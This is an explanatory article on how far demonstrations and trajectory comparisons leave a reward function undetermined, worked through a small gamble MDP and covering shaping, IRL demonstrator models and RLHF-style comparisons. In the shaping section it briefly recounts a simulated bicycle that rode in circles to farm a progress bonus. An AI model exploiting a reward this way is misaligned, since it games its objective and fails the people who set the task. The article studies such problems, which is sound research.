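# Reward ambiguity by feedback type, and what combining feedback types removes

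## What does it mean for feedback to leave a reward ambiguous?

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with inferring a goal from human feedback. The goal takes the form of a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen at each step of a task. A program then searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Engineers use reward learning when they cannot choose suitable numbers by hand, which is usually the case outside games and toy problems. People give feedback by demonstrating the task, comparing two attempts at it, rating an attempt, or stepping in to correct one.

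Usually more than one reward function fits the feedback, and more data rules out only some of them. For example, two reward functions can lead a demonstrator to act in exactly the same way, in which case no number of demonstrations will tell them apart. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, in general, if two rewards produce data with the same probability distribution, no estimator that uses only those data can distinguish them. The ambiguity of a feedback type is the set of reward functions that would still fit equally well with unlimited data, and this set is different for demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and corrections. Statisticians and economists call this problem partial identifiability.

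### The setting, and a gamble

The standard model for this kind of problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a distribution over start states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. It also has transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. R assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to every transition, that is, to every triple of state, action and next state. A trajectory is a path s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … through the process, and its return G is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

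G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. An optimal policy achieves the highest expected return. A terminal state is one that the process never leaves and that gives no further reward.

The gamble example is roughly the smallest MDP in which reward ambiguity has interesting effects. It has one start state and two actions. The safe action always leads to an outcome worth c. The gamble leads to a good outcome worth g with probability p, and otherwise to a bad outcome worth b. All three outcomes are terminal. The true values are g = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.4, but a learner has to infer them from feedback, all of which comes from a world in which p = 0.5.

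One more object is needed, the Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following some given policy afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where V(s′) is the expected return from the next state onwards and the expectation runs over the possible next states. In the gamble example V is zero after the first step, so the Q-value of the gamble is p·g + (1 − p)·b = 0.5 and the Q-value of the safe option is 0.4. The gamble is the optimal choice, by a margin of 0.1.

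### Feedback as a function of the reward

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) formalized ambiguity by treating each data source as a function f. This function maps a reward function to whatever a learner would observe with unlimited data if that reward were the true one. The output is a policy for demonstrations and might be a ranking of all trajectories for comparisons. When feedback arrives as noisy samples, the output can be a probability distribution.

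Let R* be the true reward. The learner observes f(R*) and settles on some reward R′ for which f(R′) = f(R*). Nothing in the data favours one such R′ over another. So f divides all reward functions into groups, where two rewards share a group exactly when f gives the same output for both. Skalse and colleagues call this the invariance partition of f. From the data, the learner can narrow the reward down only to the group that contains R*.

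The same construction works for whatever someone wants to do with the learned reward. A task is a function h, for example the function that takes a reward and returns the optimal policies. Learning the wrong reward does no damage to the task if h gives the same output for it as for the true one. The task therefore tolerates the ambiguity of the data source exactly when

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies h(R₁) = h(R₂), for all rewards R₁ and R₂.

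Skalse and colleagues write this as f ≤ h and read it as "f is no more ambiguous than h". If f and g are two data sources, and f ≤ g but not g ≤ f, then data from f carry strictly more information about the reward than data from g.

Suppose the learner in the gamble example is given only the two Q-values at the start state, 0.5 and 0.4. It can conclude that c = 0.4 and g + b = 1. Infinitely many pairs (g, b) satisfy the second equation, including the true pair (1, 0), (0.8, 0.2), (50, −49) and (0, 1), in which the "bad" outcome is the better one. The learner can still choose correctly between the gamble and the safe option at p = 0.5, because every pair gives the gamble a value of 0.5 and the safe option is worth 0.4. But it can't tell someone which outcome of the gamble to hope for, because the pairs differ on which outcome has the higher reward.

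Processing the data further cannot make the reward less ambiguous. If g can be computed from f, meaning that g(R) = m(f(R)) for some function m, then f ≤ g, because when f(R₁) = f(R₂), applying m to both sides gives g(R₁) = g(R₂). So g fails to distinguish any rewards that f fails to distinguish, and it may lose more information. For instance, a record of which action has the higher Q-value leaves out how much higher it is. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if f has too little information for a task, then so does every data source derived from f, so nobody needs to check those sources one by one.

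The Q-function shows how far this reaches. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives

E[R(s, a, s′)] = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

If the policy and transition probabilities are known, the Q-function determines the expected immediate reward of every action, and those expected rewards determine the Q-function. For a given expected reward, the Q-function therefore doesn't depend on how an action's reward is divided among its possible next states. The same is true of anything computed from a Q-function, including most formal models of a demonstrator.

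Some pairs of sources cannot be ranked this way. Q-values change when the value of a state shifts, but they do not determine how reward is divided between next states. Numerical returns for whole trajectories do determine that division, but some shifts in state value leave them unchanged. Neither source is more ambiguous than the other, and in cases like this a second source can remove ambiguity that the first leaves.

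### Five ways to change a reward

The groups of indistinguishable rewards are infinite, so Skalse and colleagues describe them by the changes that turn one member into another. The table defines the five kinds of change that matter most and applies each to the true values of the gamble example, with p = 0.5.

| Change | What it does | Instance, from (g, b, c) = (1, 0, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Picks a number Φ(s) for each state, zero at terminal states, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each transition | Φ(start) = 0.1 gives (0.9, −0.1, 0.3) |
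| S′-redistribution | Moves reward between the possible next states of an action and keeps the action's expected reward the same | (0.8, 0.2, 0.4): the gamble still averages 0.5 |
| Positive scaling | Multiplies every reward by the same positive constant | Doubling gives (2, 0, 0.8) |
| Masking | Lets the reward vary freely on a chosen set of transitions | A reward of 1,000 for taking the safe option and landing in the good outcome, which never happens |
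| Optimality-preserving transformation | Changes the reward in any way that keeps the same actions optimal in every state | (1, 0, −5): the gamble is still the better choice |

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced potential shaping. The potential Φ assigns a number to each state. For each transition, shaping subtracts from the reward the potential of the state the learner leaves and adds the discounted potential of the state it enters. In the gamble example, only the start state can have a nonzero potential, so shaping subtracts the same number from g, b and c.

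S′-redistribution depends on the transition probabilities. At p = 0.5, a rise of 0.1 in b balances a cut of 0.1 in g, but at p = 0.8 the same cut needs a rise of 0.4. The transformation also requires a reward that can vary with the next state. Many papers define rewards on state and action only, so the whole gamble gets a single reward of 0.5 and there is nothing to redistribute. However, Skalse and Abate point out that replacing a reward with its expectation gives an equivalent reward only relative to one particular set of transition probabilities.

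Masking can apply to impossible transitions or, more broadly, to unreachable ones. A transition is impossible if its probability is zero, like the one in the table. It is unreachable if no path from a start state includes it, which also covers possible transitions from states the agent can't reach. Masking impossible transitions is a special case of S′-redistribution, since they have zero weight in the expectation.

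The formal definition of an optimality-preserving transformation uses a function Ψ, which plays the part of a new optimal value function. The new reward R₂ qualifies if some Ψ satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under the old reward. For (1, 0, −5), set Ψ to 0.5 at the start and to zero at the outcomes. The gamble gives 0.5, which equals Ψ(start), and the safe option gives −5, which falls short, so the condition holds.

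This wide class of optimality-preserving transformations includes potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling. In a single choice between two options, those three together can produce every transformation in the class. This is no longer true when there is a third option, truly worth 0.2. An optimality-preserving transformation may then swap the values of the two inferior options, so that 0.4 and 0.2 become 0.2 and 0.4. Shaping, redistribution and scaling cannot do this, because they preserve the order of the actions in each state. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains the exact result that two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

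The right standard depends on how the learned reward will be used. If an algorithm will find an optimal policy, only the set of optimal actions matters. Skalse and colleagues note that practical reinforcement learning algorithms often don't guarantee this, which makes it prudent to require the learned reward to rank all policies correctly. Then an algorithm that finds only the second-best policy under the learned reward has also found the second-best policy under the true reward.

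Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the MDP, potential shaping and positive scaling are the only reward changes that are safe for optimal policies. S′-redistribution is also safe and is not shaping, but this does not contradict their result. The formula for shaping does not use the transition probabilities, so shaping is safe whatever they are. S′-redistribution and optimality-preserving transformations are defined using particular transition probabilities and are safe only for those.

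### Why shaping drops out of the return

Shaping changes the reward on every step, so it is not obvious that it should leave decisions alone. To see why it does, add up the shaping terms along a trajectory, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. As n grows, γⁿ shrinks to zero while Φ stays bounded, so the shaped return of a complete trajectory is

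G′ = G − Φ(s₀).

For example, if γ = 0.9 and a path passes through states with potentials 2, 5 and 0, the last of them terminal, the first step adds 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. The second adds 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5, which is −4.5 after discounting. The middle state's potential cancels, and the total is −2, the negative of the start state's potential.

Two trajectories from the same start state therefore keep the same difference in return. If Φ has the same value k in every start state, the shaping is called "k-initial" and the returns of all trajectories shift by the same amount. If k = 0, the returns do not change. For every policy, the shaped Q-values are Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s), so the Q-values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount and the best action stays the same.

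Bonuses that do not come from a potential can change which policy is optimal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, gives the example of a bicycle that receives −1 for every move and 100 for reaching a goal. If a designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back earns −1. Each round trip then gains 1, so the bicycle earns more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point because its designers had rewarded progress without penalising retreat. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 per state towards the goal, a move back loses an extra 3 and the round trip totals −2, the same as without a bonus.

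This cancellation requires the potential to be zero at terminal states and to stay fixed over time. If the safe outcome in the gamble example had a potential of 1, with γ = 0.9 and Φ(start) = 0, its reward would rise from 0.4 to 1.3 and the safe option would wrongly overtake the gamble. If Φ changes between one step and the next, neighbouring terms no longer cancel. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) stresses the need for a fixed potential because many current training methods revise their bonuses as they go.

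### When ambiguity is harmless

Ambiguity is decision-relevant when the remaining rewards have different optimal policies in the environment of use. Otherwise, it is harmless for choosing a policy. The number of remaining rewards and the distance between them are poor guides to which case applies. Suppose the learner knows that g = 1 and b = 0 but has only a range for c. If c could be anything from −1,000 to 0.49, the gamble is the right choice for every value in the range, so the ambiguity is harmless. A range from 0.39 to 0.51 is thousands of times narrower, but if c is actually 0.4, a learner that settles on 0.51 will take the safe option and receive 0.4 instead of the 0.5 it could expect from the gamble.

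Skalse and Abate define the size of a set of rewards as its diameter, the greatest distance between any two members under a chosen distance measure. They caution that the diameter leaves out much of the structure. A feedback source whose sets all have small diameters can still fail to distinguish two rewards that a source with larger sets can distinguish.

All of this assumes a learner with unlimited data and a correct model of how people produce their feedback. With limited data, the feasible set, which contains the rewards consistent with the feedback received, is generally larger. More data removes these extra rewards but not the ambiguity of the feedback source. The model may also be incorrect. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations rarely match the standard assumptions about how demonstrators choose. When those assumptions fail, the true reward may not be among the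 rewards that fit the data, and then agreement among those rewards on a policy is no evidence that the policy is right.

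## What do demonstrations leave undetermined?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone who watches an optimal controller can recover its cost function. To conclude anything about the reward, the learner has to assume a behavioural model, which is a rule for how a demonstrator with a given reward chooses actions. Three models are standard. An optimal demonstrator takes only the best actions, a Boltzmann-rational one takes better actions more often, and a maximum-causal-entropy one gives up some return to behave more randomly.

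It helps to split the reward into parts before comparing the models. Let V(s) be the return that an optimal policy expects from state s. Let ζ(s, a) be the shortfall of action a, meaning the expected return lost by taking a once and acting optimally afterwards. The Bellman equation then becomes

E[R(s, a, s′)] = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a).

In the gamble example V(start) is 0.5, the gamble has a shortfall of 0 and the safe option has a shortfall of 0.1.

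The terms with V are potential shaping with Φ = −V, averaged over the next states, so changing them doesn't affect which action a demonstrator prefers. Behaviour, like anything computed from Q-values, also doesn't reveal how the reward is divided between next states. Demonstrations can therefore only give information about the shortfalls, and how much they give depends on which of the three models the demonstrator follows.

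### Optimal demonstrators

Actions that an optimal demonstrator takes have zero shortfall. The actions it never takes are harder to interpret because they might be either worse or equally good.

Skalse and colleagues mostly study the first case. They call an optimal policy maximally supportive if it takes every optimal action with positive probability. The learner then knows which shortfalls are zero and which are positive, but not how large the positive ones are. They prove that such a policy determines the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations. The definition of those transformations includes a function Ψ, where Ψ(s) must equal E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] for actions that are optimal under the true reward and exceed it for all others. Every state has at least one optimal action, so Ψ(s) is the maximum of that expression over all actions. This is the Bellman equation for the optimal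 value function of R₂, which has only one solution. Ψ is therefore that value function, and the actions that reach equality are the optimal actions of R₂.

By construction, this ambiguity is harmless for finding an optimal policy in the same environment, but it can matter for ranking policies, because an optimal demonstrator never shows which of two inferior options is worse.

In the second case, the demonstrator follows one optimal policy, but there may be others. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, the policy is optimal when, in every state, the demonstrated action leads to next states whose average value under that policy is at least as high as for any other action. A constant reward, such as zero, gives every state the same value, so it meets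 this condition for any policy.

In the gamble example, a maximally supportive demonstrator who always gambles reveals that (g + b)/2 > c. If the learner doesn't assume the demonstrator is maximally supportive, it can infer only that (g + b)/2 ≥ c, which g = b = c = 0 satisfies. A learner that settles on this zero reward has no reason to prefer the gamble, and it gives up 0.1 if it takes the safe option.

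Ng and Russell addressed this by choosing, from the rewards that fit, one that separates the demonstrated policy as much as possible from the alternatives. This avoids the zero reward, but the extra information comes from the designer, not the demonstrations. If rewards in the gamble example must lie between 0 and 1, the criterion gives g = b = 1 and c = 0. That reward leads to the right action, but it overstates tenfold how far the safe option falls short of the gamble and makes the bad outcome as desirable as the good one.

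Under the weaker assumption, rewards also no longer divide into separate groups. The zero reward fits a demonstrator who always gambles and one who never does, while the true reward fits only the first. Skalse and colleagues argue that wrongly assuming a maximally supportive demonstrator does little harm when the goal is an optimal policy, because the learner may treat some optimal actions as suboptimal but won't treat a suboptimal action as optimal.

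The theorem also requires that the demonstrator's policy depend only on which actions are optimal. Otherwise, a demonstrator with two equally good actions could, in principle, encode the whole reward function in the decimal digits of the probability of choosing the first. The theorem has to exclude this possibility, even though nobody expects people to do it.

### Mistakes that depend on the reward

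A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to exp(−βζ(s, a)), where β is the rationality coefficient. Comparing an action with the best one in the same state gives

ζ(s, a) = (1/β) log [π(best action | s) / π(a | s)].

If the learner knows β, it can therefore calculate the exact size of every shortfall from the policy. With β = 1, the demonstrator in the gamble example gambles with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.1)), or 52.5% of the time. The log-odds of 52.5% are 0.1, so the learner concludes that (g + b)/2 − c = 0.1. Doubling all the rewards would raise the share of gambles to 55.0%, but it would not change an optimal demonstrator's behavior.

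The maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator maximizes expected return plus a bonus of 1/β times the entropy, or randomness, of its choice at each step. For this demonstrator Q and V include the bonuses from later steps, V also includes the current one, and the best policy is

π(a | s) = exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]).

Taking logarithms gives Q(s, a) = V(s) + (1/β) log π(a | s). The Bellman equation also says that Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]. Equating the two and solving for the reward gives

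E[R(s, a, s′)] = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The first term on the right is observable. Cao and colleagues prove that the policy puts no constraint at all on V. Pick any function v of the state, zero at terminal states, and use it in place of V to define a reward by this formula. Let D(s) be the difference between the true value function of that reward and v(s). Substituting the reward into the definition of the value function gives

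exp(βD(s)) = Σₐ π(a | s) exp(βγE[D(s′)]).

Let M be the largest value of D. The right-hand side is an average of terms that are at most exp(βγM), so M ≤ γM. Since γ is less than 1, M cannot be positive. The same argument shows that the smallest value of D cannot be negative. D is therefore zero everywhere, so v is the value function of the new reward, and the demonstrator's policy is optimal for that reward.

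In the gamble example with β = 1, log π is −0.644 for the gamble and −0.744 for the safe option. The true V(start), including the entropy bonus, is 1.144, and adding it to each log π recovers the expected rewards of 0.5 and 0.4. A learner that uses V(start) = 0 gets −0.644 and −0.744 instead, and with V(start) = 2 it gets 1.356 and 1.256. The gamble's value is 0.1 higher than the safe option's in all three cases.

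Cao and colleagues also give a counting argument. With n states and k actions, there are nk expected rewards. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n free, one for each state. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the same count. Both papers use rewards that do not depend on the next state. In the gamble example, such rewards leave one free number, V(start). Letting the reward depend on the outcome adds another, because the demonstrator's choices depend on g and b only through their average.

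Skalse and colleagues show that, for both noisy models, the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The models share this ambiguity because both turn Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each value and divides by the sum of the exponentials. In a 2025 doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse proves that the only change to the values that leaves the softmax unchanged is adding the same constant to all of them. Adding a constant to all the Q-values in a state amounts to potential shaping, and the Q-values themselves determine the reward up to S′-redistribution. Since neither transformation affects the ranking of policies, the remaining ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the demonstrations took place. The two models can still lead to different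 rewards from the same policy in tasks of more than one step, because only one of them counts the entropy of later choices as part of the value.

Some IRL algorithms implicitly choose a V, even though the demonstrations leave it free. One popular family assumes that the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its total reward. Cao and colleagues point out that this is analogous to assuming that V is constant, and therefore that the demonstrator is myopic and attends only to immediate reward. Demonstrations of the same reward under a second discount factor, or in sufficiently different environments, can instead provide evidence about V.

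### Why random noise does not help

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator reveals more about the reward than one who makes no mistakes, because the more reward a mistake would lose, the less often it makes that mistake. An ε-greedy demonstrator takes a random action with probability ε and an optimal one otherwise, so its mistakes have no such pattern. With ε = 0.2, it gambles 90% of the time in the gamble example, whether the safe option is worth 0.49 or −1,000. Anyone who knows ε and the set of optimal actions in each state can compute the ε-greedy policy, so its demonstrations cannot be used to distinguish any rewards that a maximally supportive optimal policy leaves ambiguous.

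With limited data, the size of β also matters. Suppose the learner wants to estimate the 0.1 difference in the gamble example with a standard error of 0.05. If β = 1, the demonstrator's behaviour is close to a coin flip, and the learner needs to see about 1,600 choices. If β = 10, it needs about 20. If β = 100, the demonstrator takes the safe option once in about 22,000 choices, so a learner with a few hundred observations will probably see none of these mistakes and will know little more than it would from an optimal demonstrator. With unlimited data, the learner could recover the difference exactly at either β = 1 or β = 100.

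### Seeing trajectories instead of the policy

The analysis so far assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's action probabilities in every state. Real demonstrations are trajectories, from which the learner estimates those probabilities by counting actions in each state. This works only in states the demonstrator visits.

Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators take every action with positive probability, so with unlimited data they visit every reachable state. Skalse and colleagues prove that observing their trajectories instead of the full policy adds only one kind of ambiguity, a mask of unreachable transitions, which means the rewards on those transitions could take any value.

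An optimal demonstrator may never visit large parts of the environment. Suppose the safe option in the gamble example led to a room with a further choice inside, and the gamble were still better overall. The optimal demonstrator would never enter the room, so the learner would not see what it chooses there. The rewards inside could be almost anything, as long as entering remained worse than the gamble. If the best reward in the room were 100 and γ = 0.9, the reward for entering would have to be below 0.5 − 0.9 × 100 = −89.5.

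Skalse and colleagues describe this ambiguity with a more general optimality-preserving transformation, which keeps the optimal actions the same in the states that the demonstrator visits and lets them vary elsewhere. The reward isn't completely free in the unvisited states, because the rewards for entering them may have to offset the rewards inside. The ambiguity is harmless for an agent that starts where the demonstrator did and follows an optimal policy for the learned reward, but an agent that ends up in the room by accident gets no reliable guidance.

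Random mistakes help here, because an ε-greedy demonstrator sometimes walks into the room and then mostly takes the best action there. If it uses all of the optimal actions, its trajectories show which actions are optimal in every reachable state, but not how much worse the other actions are.

### Demonstrators with a known margin of error

Boltzmann noise is a strong assumption about how people make mistakes. A weaker assumption is that the learner knows roughly how good each demonstrator is. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, give the example of a racing team that can watch professional, test and junior drivers. Their model has one optimal expert and several others, each with an upper bound ξ on how much less return that expert gets than the optimal one from any state. They do not assume that the optimal expert shows every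 optimal action.

Each additional expert puts an upper limit on some of the shortfalls. From any starting state, the discounted shortfalls of the actions this expert takes must add up to at most ξ on average. In the gamble example, suppose that the optimal expert always gambles and a second expert always plays safe, with ξ = 0.15. The learner can conclude that the safe option is worse than the gamble by between 0 and 0.15. If the second expert played safe only half the time, the limit would be 0.3 for the same ξ.

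The second expert adds nothing if it behaves exactly like the first. It also adds nothing if ξ is at least 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible shortfall when rewards lie between 0 and 1. An additional expert is most useful when it behaves quite differently from the optimal one but performs nearly as well. Even then, additional experts cannot rule out the zero reward, because they only limit how large the shortfalls can be, and under the zero reward every shortfall is zero.

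Learning from additional experts can also require more data. Poiani and colleagues consider a learner that can query any state and action in a simulator and receives a sample action from every expert each time. They prove that, in the worst case, estimating the feasible set to a given accuracy is at least as hard as with a single expert. It can be much harder if the additional experts take some actions only rarely, because the limit on an action's shortfall is inversely proportional to how often the expert takes it, and a rare action's frequency is difficult to estimate.

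In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do not assume an optimal expert. Each demonstrator comes with a declared bound on how much return it loses compared with the best possible policy, and the learner keeps the rewards that satisfy every bound. For example, let x = (g + b)/2 − c be the advantage of the gamble, whose true value is 0.1. Ana gambles 80% of the time and has a declared bound of 0.04. If x is positive, she loses 0.2x, so x can be at most 0.2. If x is negative, she loses 0.8 times its size, so x is at least −0.05. Ben never gambles and has a declared bound of 0.12, so x can be at most 0.12 but can take any negative value. Together, the two bounds leave a range from −0.05 to 0.12.

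This range includes rewards for which the safe option is better, so the ambiguity can change which option a learner chooses. Demonstrations from an optimal expert would have excluded those rewards. Kim and colleagues measure the ambiguity by the largest loss that the truly optimal policy would suffer under any of the remaining rewards, which is 0.05 here. This differs from regret, which is the learner's loss under the true reward. A learner that settles on x = −0.05 takes the safe option and has a regret of 0.1.

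Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of remaining rewards as long as the earlier bounds stay in place. For rewards that are non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, Kim and colleagues show that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator visits some pairs that the others missed and its declared bound is small enough. The bound must be below the discounted share of its visits to those new pairs, divided by the number of pairs already covered. For example, if 30% of its discounted visits are to new pairs and the others have covered 10 pairs, a bound below 0.03 is enough.

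They also prove two guarantees about how close the remaining rewards are to rewards that make the optimal policy optimal. The first applies when a demonstrator, or a mixture of several, is almost optimal and has a small declared bound. The second does not require anyone to be nearly optimal, but the demonstrators must vary enough that every seriously wrong reward would make at least one of them exceed its bound. The gamble example has too few options to meet this condition.

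Kim and colleagues compare this approach with two common methods that fit a single reward to all the demonstrations, one based on maximum entropy and the other on rankings of demonstrators. They construct datasets for which their guarantee becomes as tight as desired, but under every reward the other methods can return, the optimal policy still scores worse than some alternative by a fixed amount. The guarantees depend on the declared bounds being true. If Ben's bound were 0.05, the learner would conclude that x is at most 0.05 and exclude the true value, and nothing in the remaining range would reveal the error. Even with correct bounds, a constant reward always fits because no demonstrator loses anything under it, so Kim and colleagues add criteria for choosing among the remaining rewards.

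## What do trajectory comparisons leave undetermined?

In a trajectory comparison, a person judges which of two attempts at a task is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, relies mainly on these comparisons. Unlike a demonstration, a comparison can be about outcomes as well as actions. For example, a person can say they prefer a gamble that ends well to one that ends badly, even though no action guarantees either outcome.

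The usual model assumes that the person judges each trajectory by its return and makes mistakes with Boltzmann noise:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[G(A) − G(B)])).

A noiseless comparison always favours the trajectory with the higher return. Under both models, people may compare full trajectories, which begin in a start state, or fragments, which are finite pieces that can begin in any state. They may also compare lotteries, which assign probabilities to several full trajectories, by their expected return. The table lists what Skalse and colleagues proved about each variant's ambiguity with unlimited data, and what each variant reveals in the gamble example.

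| Comparison | Remaining ambiguity | Gamble example |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments, Boltzmann noise | Masking of impossible transitions | g = 1, b = 0, c = 0.4 |
| Full trajectories, Boltzmann noise | k-initial shaping, masking of unreachable transitions | g − c = 0.6 and c − b = 0.4 |
| Fragments, noiseless | Masking of impossible transitions, plus at least positive scaling and at most any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero | g > c > b = 0 |
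| Full trajectories, noiseless | At least k-initial shaping, positive scaling and masking of unreachable transitions | g > c > b |
| Lotteries, noiseless | k-initial shaping, positive scaling, masking of unreachable transitions | g − c is 1.5 times c − b |

### From choice frequencies to rewards

With Boltzmann noise, the learner can turn the frequency P with which people choose A over B into a difference in return:

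G(A) − G(B) = (1/β) log [P / (1 − P)].

Suppose β = 1 in the gamble example, and people prefer the good outcome to the safe one 64.6% of the time and the safe outcome to the bad one 59.9% of the time. The log-odds of these preferences give the reward gaps, g − c = 0.6 and c − b = 0.4. At p = 0.5, the gamble's advantage is half the first gap minus half the second, which is 0.1. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's choices reveal the same 0.1, but not the two gaps.

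The frequencies do not determine the overall level of the returns. The values (6, 5, 5.4) for g, b and c fit the frequencies as well as (1, 0, 0.4). In larger environments, too, the learner can compare every trajectory with one reference trajectory and find all the returns up to a single additive constant.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, on reachable transitions, every such constant shift comes from k-initial shaping. Suppose that G − G′ = k for every trajectory from a start state, where G and G′ are the returns under the rewards R and R′. Take any reachable state s and a path of n steps that leads to it from a start state. Let H and H′ be the discounted rewards along this path under R and R′. If ξ is any continuation from s, the whole trajectory returns H + γⁿG(ξ) under R and H′ + γⁿG′(ξ) under R′. These differ by k, so

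G(ξ) − G′(ξ) = (k − H + H′) / γⁿ.

The right-hand side does not depend on ξ, so the return under R minus the return under R′ is the same for every continuation from s. We write Φ(s) for this difference. At a start state the path can be empty, which gives Φ = k. Suppose a continuation begins with a transition from s to s′. Its return is the reward for that transition plus γ times the return from s′, so Φ(s) = R − R′ + γΦ(s′). Rearranging gives R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential shaping.

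S′-redistribution is not on this list because each trajectory records the state that followed each action. Comparisons can therefore reveal how an action's reward varies with the next state, which demonstrations never do.

Comparing fragments removes the last constant because a fragment can be empty. An empty fragment has zero return, so comparing it with a single transition gives that transition's reward. If people prefer the good outcome to nothing 73.1% of the time, then g = 1. Skalse and colleagues point out that the result depends on allowing such flexible comparisons. It is not obvious how to ask a person to compare an outcome with nothing, and many datasets only pair fragments of equal length.

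Both results for Boltzmann noise also assume that the learner knows β. If it doesn't, the scale of the reward is also undetermined, because halving β and doubling every reward leaves all the frequencies unchanged. Scaling the reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policies are optimal.

### Why mistakes carry information

In the gamble example, a noiseless labeller always prefers the good outcome to the safe one and the safe one to the bad one. The learner finds out only that g > c > b, however often it repeats the questions. If g = 1 and b = 0, c could be anything between 0 and 1. This ambiguity can change the decision, because at p = 0.5 the gamble is the right choice only when c is below 0.5. If the true c is 0.4, a learner that settles on c = 0.6 plays safe and has a regret of 0.1.

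Economists call information about order ordinal and information about the size of differences cardinal. Comparisons with Boltzmann noise give cardinal information because people make fewer mistakes when the gap between the two trajectories' returns is large. They also give the order, because people choose the better trajectory more than half the time. Noisy comparisons are therefore never more ambiguous than noiseless ones, by the earlier rule that processing data cannot reduce ambiguity.

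This advantage depends on the form of the noise. If people instead pick the worse trajectory 10% of the time regardless of the gap, they choose the better one 90% of the time in every comparison, and a learner can infer only the order of the trajectories, as with an ε-greedy demonstrator. A learner that wrongly assumed Boltzmann noise with β = 1 would interpret each 90% as a gap of 2.2 and conclude that the gamble and the safe option are equally good.

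In this case a third comparison would expose the mistake. Under Boltzmann noise, log-odds add along a chain of comparisons, so people who prefer good to safe and safe to bad each 90% of the time should prefer good to bad 98.8% of the time. With a constant error rate, they would do so only 90% of the time.

With β = 1, the learner also needs about 850 answers to each of the two questions to estimate the gamble's advantage of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05. The total, about 1,700, is close to the 1,600 choices needed from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. As with demonstrations, a very large β would leave too few mistakes to learn from.

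### What an order can reveal

The ambiguity that remains after noiseless comparisons depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues construct an environment with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice gives a return of 1 + γ, the same as taking the second action once. A noiseless labeller reports a tie between these two fragments, which fixes the ratio of the rewards, so the only remaining ambiguity is positive scaling and masking.

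The gamble example is at the other extreme because each fragment contains at most one nonzero reward, so no comparison involves a sum of several nonzero rewards. Any change to the rewards that preserves their order and keeps b at zero fits the comparisons, including raising c from 0.4 to 0.6. Because that change alters the optimal action, Skalse and colleagues list noiseless comparisons of fragments as an exception to their finding that most common data sources are enough to find an optimal policy in a fixed environment.

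For noiseless comparisons of full trajectories, the paper proves only a lower bound on the ambiguity, and it notes that the bound isn't tight. In the gamble example, where b = 0 and g = 1, moving c from 0.4 to 0.6 leaves the order unchanged but changes the ratio of g − c to c − b from 1.5 to 0.67. Shaping and scaling preserve this ratio, so the comparisons leave more undetermined than shaping and scaling.

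Lotteries can reveal this ratio even if the person never makes mistakes. The person chooses between the safe outcome and a lottery that gives the good outcome with probability q and the bad one otherwise. They are indifferent when q = (c − b)/(g − b), which is 0.4. A learner can find this value by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. The person prefers the lottery at q = 0.5 and the safe outcome at q = 0.25, so the value lies between the two. Ten answers locate it to within 0.001, but the first is enough to determine what to do at p = 0.5.

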